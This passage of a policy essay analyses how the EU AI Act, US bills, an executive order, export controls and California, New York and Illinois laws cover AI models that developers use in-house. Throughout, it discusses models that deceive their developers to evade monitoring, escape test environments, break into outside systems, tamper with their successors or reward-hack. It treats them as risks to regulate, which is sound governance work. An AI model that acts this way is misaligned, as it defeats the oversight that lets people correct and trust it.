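A Californian developer's American staff might use a model on American servers to build the model's successor. If the model comes from its own pre-training run and nobody else has access to it, Pistillo's main argument fails, because the developer hasn't put a system into service in the Union. The opposing reading gives the same result.

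Pistillo thinks the Act could also apply through Article 2(1)(c) if the American staff sent the system's research results to colleagues in the EU who then used them. Extending this to code that ends up inside a successor sold in Europe would require a court to treat the finished successor as "output" of the system that helped to write it, which would bring a great many foreign software companies under the Act. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) notes that the matching recital instead refers to output "intended" for use in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) also mentions systems and not models, so by itself it would impose few duties.

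The Commission's guidelines might support a different argument, that building the successor is a process essential for providing it to European customers. A court would have to accept the broad meaning of "essential" and find that a process is essential to a product that doesn't exist yet. The developer will owe duties for the successor when it releases that model in the EU, but it probably owes none for the model that built the successor.

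Suppose engineers in Dublin use the same model for the same work. They are using an AI system in the Union, so the developer has put it into service there, and their employer is a deployer located there. The system is in scope unless a research exclusion applies, which is unlikely when the work is meant to produce a commercial successor. But being in scope brings few duties, because the system isn't high-risk.

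On Pistillo's reading, the developer has placed the model on the market and owes the full set of duties for systemic risk. An opponent would reply that using the model to build a successor is a purely internal process, or that the model is still in research. If the model's training exceeded the threshold, as a frontier model's normally would, the answer may depend on whether "always" overrides the exemption for internal processes. The recital's wording better supports Pistillo, while the wording of Article 2 better supports the opponent.

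The company's structure might matter too. If an Irish subsidiary employs the engineers, the American parent has made the model available to a separate legal person. That looks more like supply than a single company using its own tool does, though a court might decide that sharing within a corporate group isn't supply on a market. A cautious developer could avoid the question by denying its Dublin office access, but the model would still do the same work in California, with the same risks.

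In the last case, a company runs a social network and uses its own model, on American servers, to rank the posts it shows to users in the EU. The ranking is the model's output and the users use it in the Union, so Article 2(1)(c) covers the system even though they never receive the model. Ranking is also part of the service the company provides to them, so the exemption for internal processes does not apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company has placed the model on the market. Weil's example of the investment firm supports the same conclusion. To dispute it, the company would have to reject the guidelines and argue that it never supplied the model to anyone.

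A company might do better to argue that its model isn't general-purpose. The European Commission doesn't count a model as general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, however much computing went into it, and gives chess and weather models as examples. A model built only to rank posts would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, but a general model that also ranks posts, as Elon Musk proposed for Grok, would not.

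Whether the Act covers an AI system therefore depends more on the system's connection to people in Europe than on how dangerous it is. The Act fairly clearly covers using AI to rank posts, but it is least likely to cover a model in California that builds its own successor, which is the use that most concerns Stix and colleagues.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, The Next Web reported that the Commission would be able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover, and that the unit responsible had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can ask a provider for information. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself and demand access,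 including to source code. A provider may face enforcement action simply for refusing or for supplying inaccurate information, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Neither the Commission nor the AI Office appears to have stated publicly since then whether these powers extend to models used only in-house. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists no Commission document on the scope of the model rules later than the July 2025 guidelines. In September 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) told clients that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear. The Commission's October study of the Code examines who inside a provider should manage systemic risk, but does not address whether models used only in-house are covered.

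OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't show that the Act required it, since a company may tell a regulator more than the law requires.

A formal request for access to an in-house model could force the EU courts to decide whether the law covers such models, because a developer that refused could contest the resulting fine there. The Commission could act sooner by revising its guidelines, which it has promised to review as the technology and the market change. It could explain in the revision how it interprets "essential" and "always", but the Court of Justice could interpret them differently.

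## The case for regulating at release

A law that applied only at release would avoid most of these disputes, because a developer knows when it has given outsiders access to a model. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, proposes a strict US version in which a regulator could test a frontier model before broad release and keep it off the market if it crossed a preset harm threshold. The article says one advantage of this power is that regulators could not interfere while a company trained, tested and refined a model, though it also mentions licences for large training runs. Anthropic has endorsed a similar power. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said governments should be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a transparent and fair statutory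 process.

Others oppose regulating development because they want less regulation overall. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for enforcing existing law against people who misuse AI. But the distinction between use and development doesn't settle whether to regulate in-house systems, because a model that helps develop another is itself in use.

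### Reasons to wait for release

Release sharply increases the number of people exposed to a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations. A developer whose 2,000 employees each hold 20 conversations a day would see one such answer about every 25 days. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the model would give about 100 dangerous answers daily, and some users would be trying to provoke them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had the public in mind when he complained that companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products.

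This reasoning works best when every conversation carries about the same risk. A model that can start training runs may do more damage in one conversation than a public chatbot does in a million. Exposure is therefore a good reason for strict rules at release, but a weaker reason to have no rules before then.

Researchers also need the freedom to build unsafe models. They learn how models deceive people partly by building deceptive ones, and a law that required every model to be safe before staff could run it would stop that work. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025) told the White House science office that Congress should bar states from regulating how companies design, develop, train and validate models. It modeled the proposal on the Airline Deregulation Act, which stopped states from regulating airlines' prices and routes. ICLE's stated aim is a uniform national market,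 but the proposal would also protect experiments from state rules. The need for this freedom is less obvious when staff use a model for routine work, and a duty to guard a model against theft would not stop anyone from experimenting with it.

With a release trigger, regulators also don't have to separate research from use. For example, they would not have to decide whether OpenAI's Codex was a research project or a working tool. But the law would still have to define release. The regulator proposed in Just Security would act when a developer wanted to make a model "broadly available". Under that definition, it would have had no role when Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the proposal.

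The last reason is secrecy. Villasenor (2025) told a congressional judiciary subcommittee that AI companies must be able to protect their investments with trade secrets, but also warned that overly broad secrecy claims could harm the market. Information about in-house systems is especially sensitive, because an account of how a company uses its best model for research could show competitors what to copy, and an account of its safeguards could help a thief. Confidential reports would reduce these dangers, though each extra copy could itself be stolen. But waiting for release doesn't guarantee that companies disclose less. One US bill with a ban triggered by release would let officials demand the models themselves.

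### Whether general law covers the rest

Supporters can also point out that general law already applies to in-house systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), in a submission to the White House, urged agencies to examine how current laws regulate AI before adding rules that might duplicate them. a16z suggests training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. ICLE wants to stop states from regulating AI development but would keep technology-neutral laws, such as consumer protection laws.

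Much of this law doesn't depend on a sale. If a developer's in-house coding agent damages another company's servers, that company can sue for negligence without having bought anything. Employees who use an unreleased model to break into a competitor's network commit the same crime as those who use a public one. A developer that has promised to keep customers' data confidential breaches its contract if an in-house model leaks the data. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to take care before anything goes wrong.

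General law has gaps, though. Computer-crime and fraud offences usually require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which may be hard to prove after a break-in by AI models, such as the one at Hugging Face. To claim negligence, a victim must identify the developer and show what it did wrong, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. A contract protects only the people who are party to it. Damages for the largest harms, such as the loss of control that Stix and colleagues fear, might be more than any company could pay. These laws give developers a reason to be careful with in-house systems, but they seldom let outsiders check those systems before they cause harm.

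### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The Department of Energy would test these systems for dangers including loss of control and "scheming behavior". The bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that uses its own system in-house has not deployed it under the bill.

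But the bill also applies to in-house systems, because only one of its two main rules depends on deployment. Under section 4(a), every covered developer must take part in the evaluation programme and, on request, provide materials such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company can become a covered developer before a model exists, by taking steps to start a training run. Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy a covered system without complying with section 4(a). Breaking either rule costs at least $1 million a day.

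If officials asked for the weights of an in-house model and the developer refused, the bill's daily fine would apply even if the company never released anything. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far when they write that systems used only within the company have "no enforcement mechanism" under the bill. But officials would still have to know whom to ask, and the ban on deployment puts no pressure on a company that doesn't intend to deploy. A developer might also argue that a model it keeps for itself doesn't meet the bill's requirement of being "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument would be harder to make for a model used to build products the company sells nationwide.

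The ban is also milder than it first appears, because a developer has to submit to testing but its system doesn't have to pass. A company could lawfully release a model that had done badly. The department would report the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days, it would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University as saying that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough". Ho also wants governments to collect reports of harmful events.

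### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A separate section directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, whether or not anyone sold or released the system.

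The 30 days come before release to partners, so the government could examine a model like Mythos Preview before any outside company received it. Developers can also ask whether a model still under development qualifies. But the order sets no date for access to a model its developer plans to keep in-house.

Officials finished the framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for its release, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found. The records included a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

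Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, says it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense if the aim is to test what the public will receive, but it also means the review may come after the company's staff have been working with the model for weeks.

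One reported detail of the review might directly affect in-house use. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to suggest that a developer's own staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model. The restriction may instead be meant to protect the copy under review, since Axios mentions it alongside secure storage and access logs, and the executive order requires safeguards against insiders when the government receives a model. Even if Nolan is right, the limit would last at most 30 days and apply only to a model the company was about to release.

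### The export-control action

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its general-use version, Fable 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

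An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had tested Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release. Mayer Brown cites reports that another company then warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. If both accounts are right, the check at release did not settle whether the model was safe to release, and the government had to improvise when new information arrived.

Although the action followed a release, it also applied inside the company. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, because export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even without a sale. On 26 June a second letter exempted those employees and certain partners for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next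 day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

So existing law can restrict in-house use, but this law applied to staff based on their nationality, not their work. An American engineer could have used Mythos 5 to build its successor without a licence. The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had previously controlled model weights but not models themselves, and in three advisory opinions it had treated remote access to software as outside export law. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

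Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes that Congress replace this system with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Both object to how the government controls release, so a fairer process would answer them and still leave most in-house use unregulated.

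### The incentive to keep models in-house

The main objection to a release trigger is that it could encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves. A developer benefits from using a model in-house whether or not it also sells it. When deciding whether to release the model, it weighs the extra revenue against the cost of complying and the help that release gives competitors. If legislators raise the cost of complying and place no duties on in-house use, companies will keep some models in-house that they would otherwise have released. Kwon and Casper argue that companies already have strong incentives to withhold systems that are too valuable or too risky to expose. The company and perhaps a few partners would then benefit from these models, while outsiders could not use or examine them.

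An earlier version of this objection concerned open models. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) uses "release" more narrowly, to mean publishing a model so that other people can run it. Large companies rarely publish their best models, so a law aimed at release in this sense would hardly affect them and would burden their open competitors. Most current proposals remove this advantage by also counting paid access as release, but companies would still gain an advantage by keeping a model in-house.

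Recent events don't show how strongly release rules encourage developers to keep models internal. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public when no US law required it to submit the model for approval, so strict release rules can't explain that decision. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that a short review need not deter release. In June 2026 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised general availability "as fast as we can", according to the Center for American Progress. The government cleared a broad launch less than two weeks later. A developer that depends on customers for revenue will usually accept a few weeks' delay. That reasoning applies less well to a model whose main value lies in automating AI research.

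Supporters can try to keep the burden of release light. The James Madison Institute, which opposes coercive rules, notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release and that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part voluntarily since 2024. Light reviews give companies less reason to withhold a model, but companies can decline voluntary ones. Legislators could instead count access by partners as release, as the executive order does, so that a developer can't avoid review by giving access only to selected partners. If the review is secret, this creates another problem. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

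A bolder reply is that some models should stay in-house. Fewer people can misuse a model that can find flaws in every major operating system if its developer withholds it. Just Security expresses relief at Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, but also notes reports that unauthorised users gained access to it within weeks. A law that applies only from release would not require a developer to guard a model it withheld.

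Legislators could reduce the incentive to keep models in-house, without weakening release rules, by giving developers some duties that apply whether or not they release anything. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does this to a degree, since it would require a company to take part in evaluations even if it kept its model in-house.

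## The case for mandatory reporting on in-house use

Under a reporting duty, a developer can keep using a model in-house before release but must tell officials what dangers that use creates and how it manages them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on this idea, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

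*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that reporting produces evidence that later laws can use. This eases a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early and may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. The argument is especially strong for in-house use because officials have so little other evidence about it.

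### How California's law covers in-house use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). On a quick reading it looks like a law about release, because it defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archived copy of the text). A developer that uses its own model only in-house has therefore not deployed it.

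But most of the law's duties don't depend on deployment. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The "catastrophic risk" the law addresses includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The risk must be that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which it does one of three things: gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

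Every large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages these risks, and must then follow it. Three of the framework's ten required subjects bear directly on in-house use. The developer has to describe how it

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally",
- protects unreleased model weights against theft and tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders,
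- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, by default every three months. A developer that breaks its own framework or fails to send a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue.

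One important duty, publishing a transparency report, applies only when a developer deploys a new model. The report must give the model's intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of the risk assessments. A model that stays in-house never needs one, so the public can read how a company approaches in-house use in general without learning that a particular in-house model exists. Legislators chose this result late in the process. According to a California Assembly analysis, one of the bill's amendments removed risk assessments of in-house models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

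### How much the wording leaves to developers

Kwon and Casper rightly criticise the law for not defining "extensively", but the omission matters less than it might because the word appears only in the item about reviewing assessments before deciding to use a model. The item on managing in-house risk and the rule on quarterly summaries refer simply to "internal use". A developer whose staff had tried a new model for a week could perhaps argue that no review was due yet, but such light use would not justify leaving the model out of its framework.

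The review still matters because it is the only check the law specifically requires before extensive in-house use begins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the law as requiring the framework to explain, before that use, what assessments and safeguards the company has in place and why it believes they are adequate. Nothing obliges a developer to state in its framework when use becomes extensive, but doing so would remove the uncertainty, and the developer would then have to keep to its own definition. Delaney and colleagues note more broadly that California and New York require companies to follow their plans but set no minimum standard for what a plan must achieve.

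The quarterly summary requirement is loosely worded. The summary must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use, so a developer that carried out few assessments would have little to summarise. The framework limits this, because the developer must say how it assesses in-house risk and then do so. But the developer also decides how often to carry out assessments. It may replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing, and it doesn't need the office's agreement.

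The office also doesn't receive the test results behind a summary, and the law gives it no express power to ask for them. The law relies instead on a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record that officials can use if a safety claim later proves wrong. That record is more useful after an accident than before one, because a framework describes what a company intends to do, and an official who reads it alongside a summary still can't tell how the model behaved. SB 53 provides for no inspections or compulsory audits, although *Trust but Verify* says the approach empowers government to verify companies' claims. Even with access, outsiders might not be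 able to check such claims.

SB 53's revenue threshold creates a gap that critics of the word "extensively" tend to miss. A company that keeps all its models in-house may sell nothing. If investors fund it and it has no large affiliates, its revenue could stay below $500 million however capable its models become, and it would not have to produce a framework or quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, because that duty applies to every frontier developer. Sales therefore help determine which companies have the framework and summary duties, even though selling or releasing a model does not trigger them. The gap is small while the leading developers all have large revenues, but it would matter for a company that treated automated AI research as its main business.

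### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form must cover whether the incident was associated with in-house use, so legislators expected reports of such incidents.

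The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The Assembly analysis shows that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. A thief could copy a developer's best unreleased model, and the developer would not have to file an incident report with the state until somebody got hurt, when the report could do little to prevent the injury.

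A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth suits in-house use best because it requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it would not clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because deceiving or breaking into another company isn't enough. Unless that break-in caused injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, California's law would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself.

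The fourth category also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Some exception of this kind is sensible, because researchers deliberately test whether models will deceive them, and a state office that received a report every time one did would soon stop reading the reports. Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also exclude structured testing from incident reports.

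The scope of such an exception matters because tests can go wrong. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If an exception covers everything that happens during a test, a developer could leave these incidents out of its reports. California's wording is better here, because an evaluation designed to provoke deception in a sealed environment is not designed to provoke an attack on somebody else's servers. A clearer rule would end the exception once a model affects anything outside the test.

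### New York and Illinois

Delaney and colleagues describe New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as substantially identical to California's law, including the items on in-house use. Charnock and colleagues confirm that New York also requires confidential quarterly summaries. The Illinois law, SB 315, was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, compared the three laws in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By late October 2026, AEI counted the Illinois law as enacted. The table combines FPF's comparison with the text of SB 53.

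| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted | Enacted between June and October 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | None listed by FPF | Required for large frontier developers |
| Registration | Not required | Large frontier developers file ownership and business details | Large frontier developers file ownership and business details |
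| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, notice of rights, anonymous internal channel | None listed by FPF | Protection from retaliation, notice of rights, anonymous internal channel |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

New York and Illinois give developers much less time to report an incident, which helps if officials need to warn other companies. But FPF notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, so the faster deadline applies to a similarly short list of events.

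The Illinois audits are the most significant addition. An auditor can compare a company's framework with what its staff do, and can examine in-house systems that customers never see. But Illinois doesn't license the auditors, so the quality of an audit depends largely on whom the developer hires and what it lets them examine.

Whistleblower protection partly makes up for the lack of audits in California. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give the employee monthly updates, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. But the term "covered employee" includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who use an in-house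 model every day are the most likely to notice odd behaviour, and many of them have no such responsibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of SB 53, but it helps them less if they have seen something dangerous that may not be illegal. Late amendments also removed contractors from SB 53's protections.

### What a useful report would contain

The state laws specify little about what an internal use risk report must contain, and two papers from 2026 propose what to include. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, propose a single standard meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. They want each report to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the in-house use is acceptably safe.

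The safety case has to address two threats: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who steals, tampers with or misuses a model. For each threat, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity.

Evidence about a model's means includes scores on public tests of coding and research skill. Delaney and colleagues also want measurements from the company's own work, such as the fraction of software tasks the model can complete in the company's codebase, because public tests may not show what a model can do with the access it has there. Other indicators concern concealment, such as whether the model can tell a test from real use and how much of its reasoning people can read. If a model plainly lacks the ability to cause serious harm, its developer can make a simple case for its safety, but that case gets weaker with every new model.

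Evidence about motive comes partly from "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unwatched chance to act against its developer. The report should also list cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Staff should also record troubling behaviour during real use, with a deliberately low threshold for what to include. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to become the most important part of the argument, since a capable model with wide access will eventually have both means and opportunity. Motive is also the hardest part to measure, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

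On opportunity, the developer reports what the model is allowed to do, which systems monitor it, and whether anyone has seriously tried to defeat those monitors. An untested monitor is weak evidence because it can fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

The indicators for insiders include how much more harm a person could do with the in-house model than with public ones, how the company vets its staff, and how many people have each level of access. Delaney and colleagues would put this material in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the company's defences would help the insiders those defences are meant to stop.

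Their standard also answers the complaint that developers decide which changes count. It doesn't take the decision away from them, but it tells them how to make it:

1. A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out.
2. If a change increases the risk from means, motive or opportunity, the developer sends an updated safety case within 14 days. A serious and unforeseen safety incident should also prompt a new one.
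3. If nothing has changed enough to require an update, the developer still reports every three months.

Adding a single tool or fixing a bug doesn't by itself bring a system into scope. The quarterly report is meant to catch many small changes that add up to a large one, which is the problem Kwon and Casper described. A developer could still understate a change, but it would have to do so in writing. The standard calls for the developer to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out, so readers can distinguish a test the company judged uninformative from one it didn't run.

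The standard's measure of acceptable risk is more questionable. A developer has to argue that its in-house use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This comparison works reasonably well for bioweapons, where an employee with an in-house model can be compared with a stranger who has a public one. It works less well for sabotage of a training run, because no public model has access to the company's training runs. The baseline also rises whenever any company releases a more dangerous system. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could similarly defend weak internal governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker.

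Charnock and colleagues organise their own proposal around questions that a developer should answer about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some of the most revealing concern everyday work. How long do models usually run without a person steering them: seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of the company's computing for running models goes to in-house models? Which uses does the company prohibit, and roughly how many employees have access? They pick out four questions as offering the most benefit for the least burden:

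- Which troubling behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do in-house models' abilities differ from those of public models in the areas that matter?
- What safety measures apply to in-house models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful of the four for assessing the dangers that Stix and colleagues describe. If people review nearly every change to the training process, a model has few chances to tamper with its successor unnoticed. A company that reviews only one change in fifty is relying on its monitoring software or on the model's good behaviour. Officials could compare the share of changes reviewed across companies and from one quarter to the next. A company could raise that share by having experts approve changes at a glance, so the question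 also covers the method of review.

The two papers differ slightly on timing. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever in-house use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They would also have developers report any new privileged use, such as generating training data, even if the old safety case still covers the risk. This rule is better for a regulator trying to learn what companies do. Under the IAPS standard alone, a developer could put a model to a new, sensitive use without reporting it immediately, as long as the developer judged the risk unchanged.

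Disclosure also has drawbacks. Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving AI system, as well as a thief, might read a description of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would publish only high-level summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its in-house models. A more awkward drawback is that a company that must disclose its problems has a reason not to look for them. SB 53's phrase "any assessment" strengthens that incentive. A fixed list of questions would weaken it, because a company would have to answer them whether or not it had investigated.

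### Reporting on AI research automation

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to making California's law the national standard, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient". In October 2026, ARI put forward a proposal on disclosing AI research automation, a kind of in-house use that SB 53 does not mention by name.

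There is a good case for singling out research automation in reporting rules. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, officials have less time to respond to each new model, and they may not learn of the speedup from releases, because a company might keep its best research models to itself. Delaney and colleagues call reporting on research automation a leading indicator of accelerating capabilities. A risk assessment can't fully replace this reporting, because a company might honestly judge each in-house model safe while its pace of development doubled.

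The IAPS standard suggests several measures:

- how much computing goes to experiments that AI models designed and coded, compared with those that people did,
- how much the company spends on running models for research, compared with researchers' salaries,
- how much less computing the company needs each year to reach the same level of performance,
- how AI models, people, and mixed teams perform on the same research tasks.

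None of these measures is precise. The salary comparison would change if the price of computing fell, even if the models did no more of the work. The results of staff surveys, which the standard also allows, depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers. Several measures moving in the same direction would be more convincing than any one of them, and a trend within one company is probably more informative than a comparison between two.

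Publication could also do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company revealed a large shift of computing towards in-house research, its competitors might feel pressure to do the same. They suggest publishing normalised or high-level figures, and reporting confidentially to regulators where even those figures would reveal too much. Confidential reporting would not remove the pressure entirely, because rivals often guess at each other's plans, but at least the law would not reveal those plans to them.

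### The federal bills

Two federal proposals from 2026 borrow heavily from the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June, and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July. The two proposals treat in-house use differently, and neither is stronger on every point.

The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require each large developer's framework to cover "managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal utilization" of a model. It would also have the government set up a confidential channel for reports on in-house risk, but it sets no reporting schedule and doesn't clearly require developers to send anything. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the framework item on managing in-house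 risk but requires a summary of that risk at least every three months, or on another schedule that the Commerce Department has agreed to. Requiring the department's agreement closes the gap in California's law that lets a developer choose its own timetable.

Both texts remove the word "extensively", so a developer would have to explain how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally at all. This is simpler than California's rule, but it raises the question of whether an engineer's first brief trial counts as use.

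Both would require developers to report unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The June draft allows 15 days for a report and leaves out models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act restores that category and shortens the deadline to 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. For in-house use, this is a clear improvement on all three state laws, because a stolen or escaped model would be reportable before it hurt anyone.

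Their treatment of changes to a model is weaker. Both define a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, and define deployment as supply to a third party, so a developer could retrain an in-house model every week without ever making a substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to write criteria for "substantial modification", but the criteria would have to fit within that definition.

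Audits would partly fix this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed them, and would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. The bill expressly includes in-house use in its work and would give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If a model's new abilities or a material change made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the organisation would have seven days to say so. That would move part of the decision about which changes count from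 the developer to an outsider.

The June draft was broader in one respect. FPF reports that it would require licensed bodies to assess all large developers every six months, with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act limits the deeper assessment to a few of the biggest companies. Like the draft, it also misses a company that sells nothing, because even its lower category requires more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as $1 billion in AI spending. A spending test alone would cover such a company.

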